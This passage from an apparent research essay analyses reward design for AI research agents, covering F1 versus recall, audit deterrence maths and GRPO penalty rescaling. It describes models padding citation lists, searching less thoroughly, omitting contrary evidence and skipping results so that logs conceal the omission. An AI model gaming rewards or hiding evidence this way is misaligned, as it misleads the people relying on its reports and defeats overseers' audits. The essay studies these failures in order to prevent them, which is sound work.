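The selective list scores much higher on F1. F1 also gives the model a sensible rule for when to stop adding papers. Another paper raises the expected score only if its chance of being in the standard is more than half the current F1. For the selective list, that chance must be at least 31%. If the reward were recall alone, any chance above zero would be enough.

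The same reversal appears in TaxoBench. Qwen3.8-Max had higher recall than OpenAI's older agent, but its F1 works out to only 12%, compared with 24% for the older agent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers. TaxoBench only tested the agents, so this isn't a training experiment either.

Adding precision to the reward creates other problems. If an obscure contrary study has a 20% chance of being in the reference standard, training on F1 should teach a model to leave it out. F1 also doesn't measure which way the studies point, so it doesn't correct one-sided selection.

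*ATTRICITE* (2026) avoids padding by allowing only one answer. Its model reads a passage from a published paper, searches for the work cited there, and is rewarded only for picking that work. An equally good source earns no reward, so the model learns to copy human authors' choices, including any bias towards famous papers or colleagues.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains agents for peer review, penalises a text with more than 3.5 citations per source. This discourages a model from citing the same few papers repeatedly, but a padded list that cites 200 different papers once each would escape the penalty.

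### A writer that holds back

A model might also search less thoroughly than it could, or leave out evidence it has read. A reward based only on the finished report can't distinguish either of these from an honest failure to find the evidence, because the reports could be identical.

Rewarding effort directly is difficult. DR Tulu's search reward counts the model's queries and reaches its maximum at three, so three nearly identical queries receive the same reward as three well-chosen ones.

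Comparing the report with the search log would expose a study that the model opened and then ignored. But if developers used that comparison as a reward, a model could score well by opening fewer documents, since the comparison can't detect the omission of a finding the model never read. The model might learn to skip any search result whose title suggests contrary evidence. That would be worse than ignoring a study it had opened, because the log would no longer list the study as opened.

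### Random audits

Developers could instead audit a random sample of reports in depth, for example by repeating the search with better access, and penalise any serious omission. Let *g* be the extra reward that a model gets by cutting corners, *q* the share of reports audited, *d* the chance that an audit flags a faulty report, *f* the chance that it wrongly flags a sound one, and *L* the penalty. On average, cutting corners doesn't pay if

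*q* × (*d* − *f*) × *L* > *g*

The false alarms matter because a model that is penalised almost as often for good work as for bad has little reason to do good work. The table shows the penalty needed to deter cutting corners if doing so gains 0.1, on a scale where a perfect report earns 1. The first two rows use the detection rates from Fox and colleagues' medical notes, and the third uses the rate for the hypothetical critic that finds 90% of gaps.

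| Audit method | Faulty reports flagged | Sound reports flagged | Penalty if 5% audited | Penalty if 20% audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the whole text | 8.3% | 6.5% | 111 | 28 |
| One long prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Hypothetical thorough audit | 90% | 5% | 2.4 | 0.6 |

A poor audit therefore needs an enormous penalty, which may not work in training. Many versions of GRPO, including the one in *ATTRICITE*, rescale the scores within each group of attempts. If one of eight reports gets a large penalty and the other seven have similar scores, the penalised report's adjusted score is about −2.6, whether the penalty was 20 or 200. With this rescaling, auditing more reports or auditing them better would do more than raising the penalty. Chen and colleagues used a version without rescaling, so a large penalty keeps its full size, but rare and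 very large penalties could make training erratic.

Thorough audits also take a lot of time. If a model wrote one report for each of DR Tulu's 9,000 training questions, auditing 5% of the reports would mean 450 audits. At 41 hours each, the screening time for the physical activity review, they would take about ten years of full-time work. Training on questions that already have a good systematic review, and hiding its list of studies from the model, would take much less work. But no penalty can deter an omission that the auditor can't find either, because *d* is then zero.

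An auditor with limited time also has to decide which part of a report to check. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) analyse a similar problem in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*. In their model, a speaker always wants a request accepted, but a listener wants to accept it only if it is justified. The speaker knows all the relevant facts, and the listener can check only one.

One of their examples can be applied to a review with three sections. Suppose the review deserves acceptance if at least two sections are sound, and every combination of sound and unsound sections is equally likely. The writer names two sections as sound. The auditor checks one of them at random and accepts the review if it is sound. Every review that deserves acceptance passes, and a review with no sound sections always fails. A review with only one sound section passes half the time, because the writer names that section and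 one other. Three of the eight combinations have only one sound section, so the auditor makes a mistake 3/8 × 1/2, or about 19%, of the time. The best rule without randomness makes a mistake 25% of the time.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for requests that depend on two facts, the best rule is wrong at most a third of the time. Let δ be the share of requests that are justified. A listener who rejects everything is wrong with probability δ. A listener who asks for both facts and checks one at random is wrong with probability at most (1 − δ)/2, because an unjustified request can succeed only if the speaker lies about at least one fact, and the check has at least a 50% chance of catching a lie. The smaller of δ and (1 − δ)/2 is largest when δ is 1/3, where both equal 1/3.

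Random checks aren't always best. In another example, the speaker has two scores between 0 and 1, and the request is justified if they add up to at least 1. A listener who accepts whenever the speaker can show a score of at least 2/3 is wrong one time in six, compared with one time in four for a random check.

In their model, there are no penalties for lying and the speaker can't change the facts. But an AI in training can change its own behaviour. If the auditor always checked the same section, the AI could learn to do that section well and neglect the rest. Choosing the section at random is therefore probably more valuable in training than in these examples.
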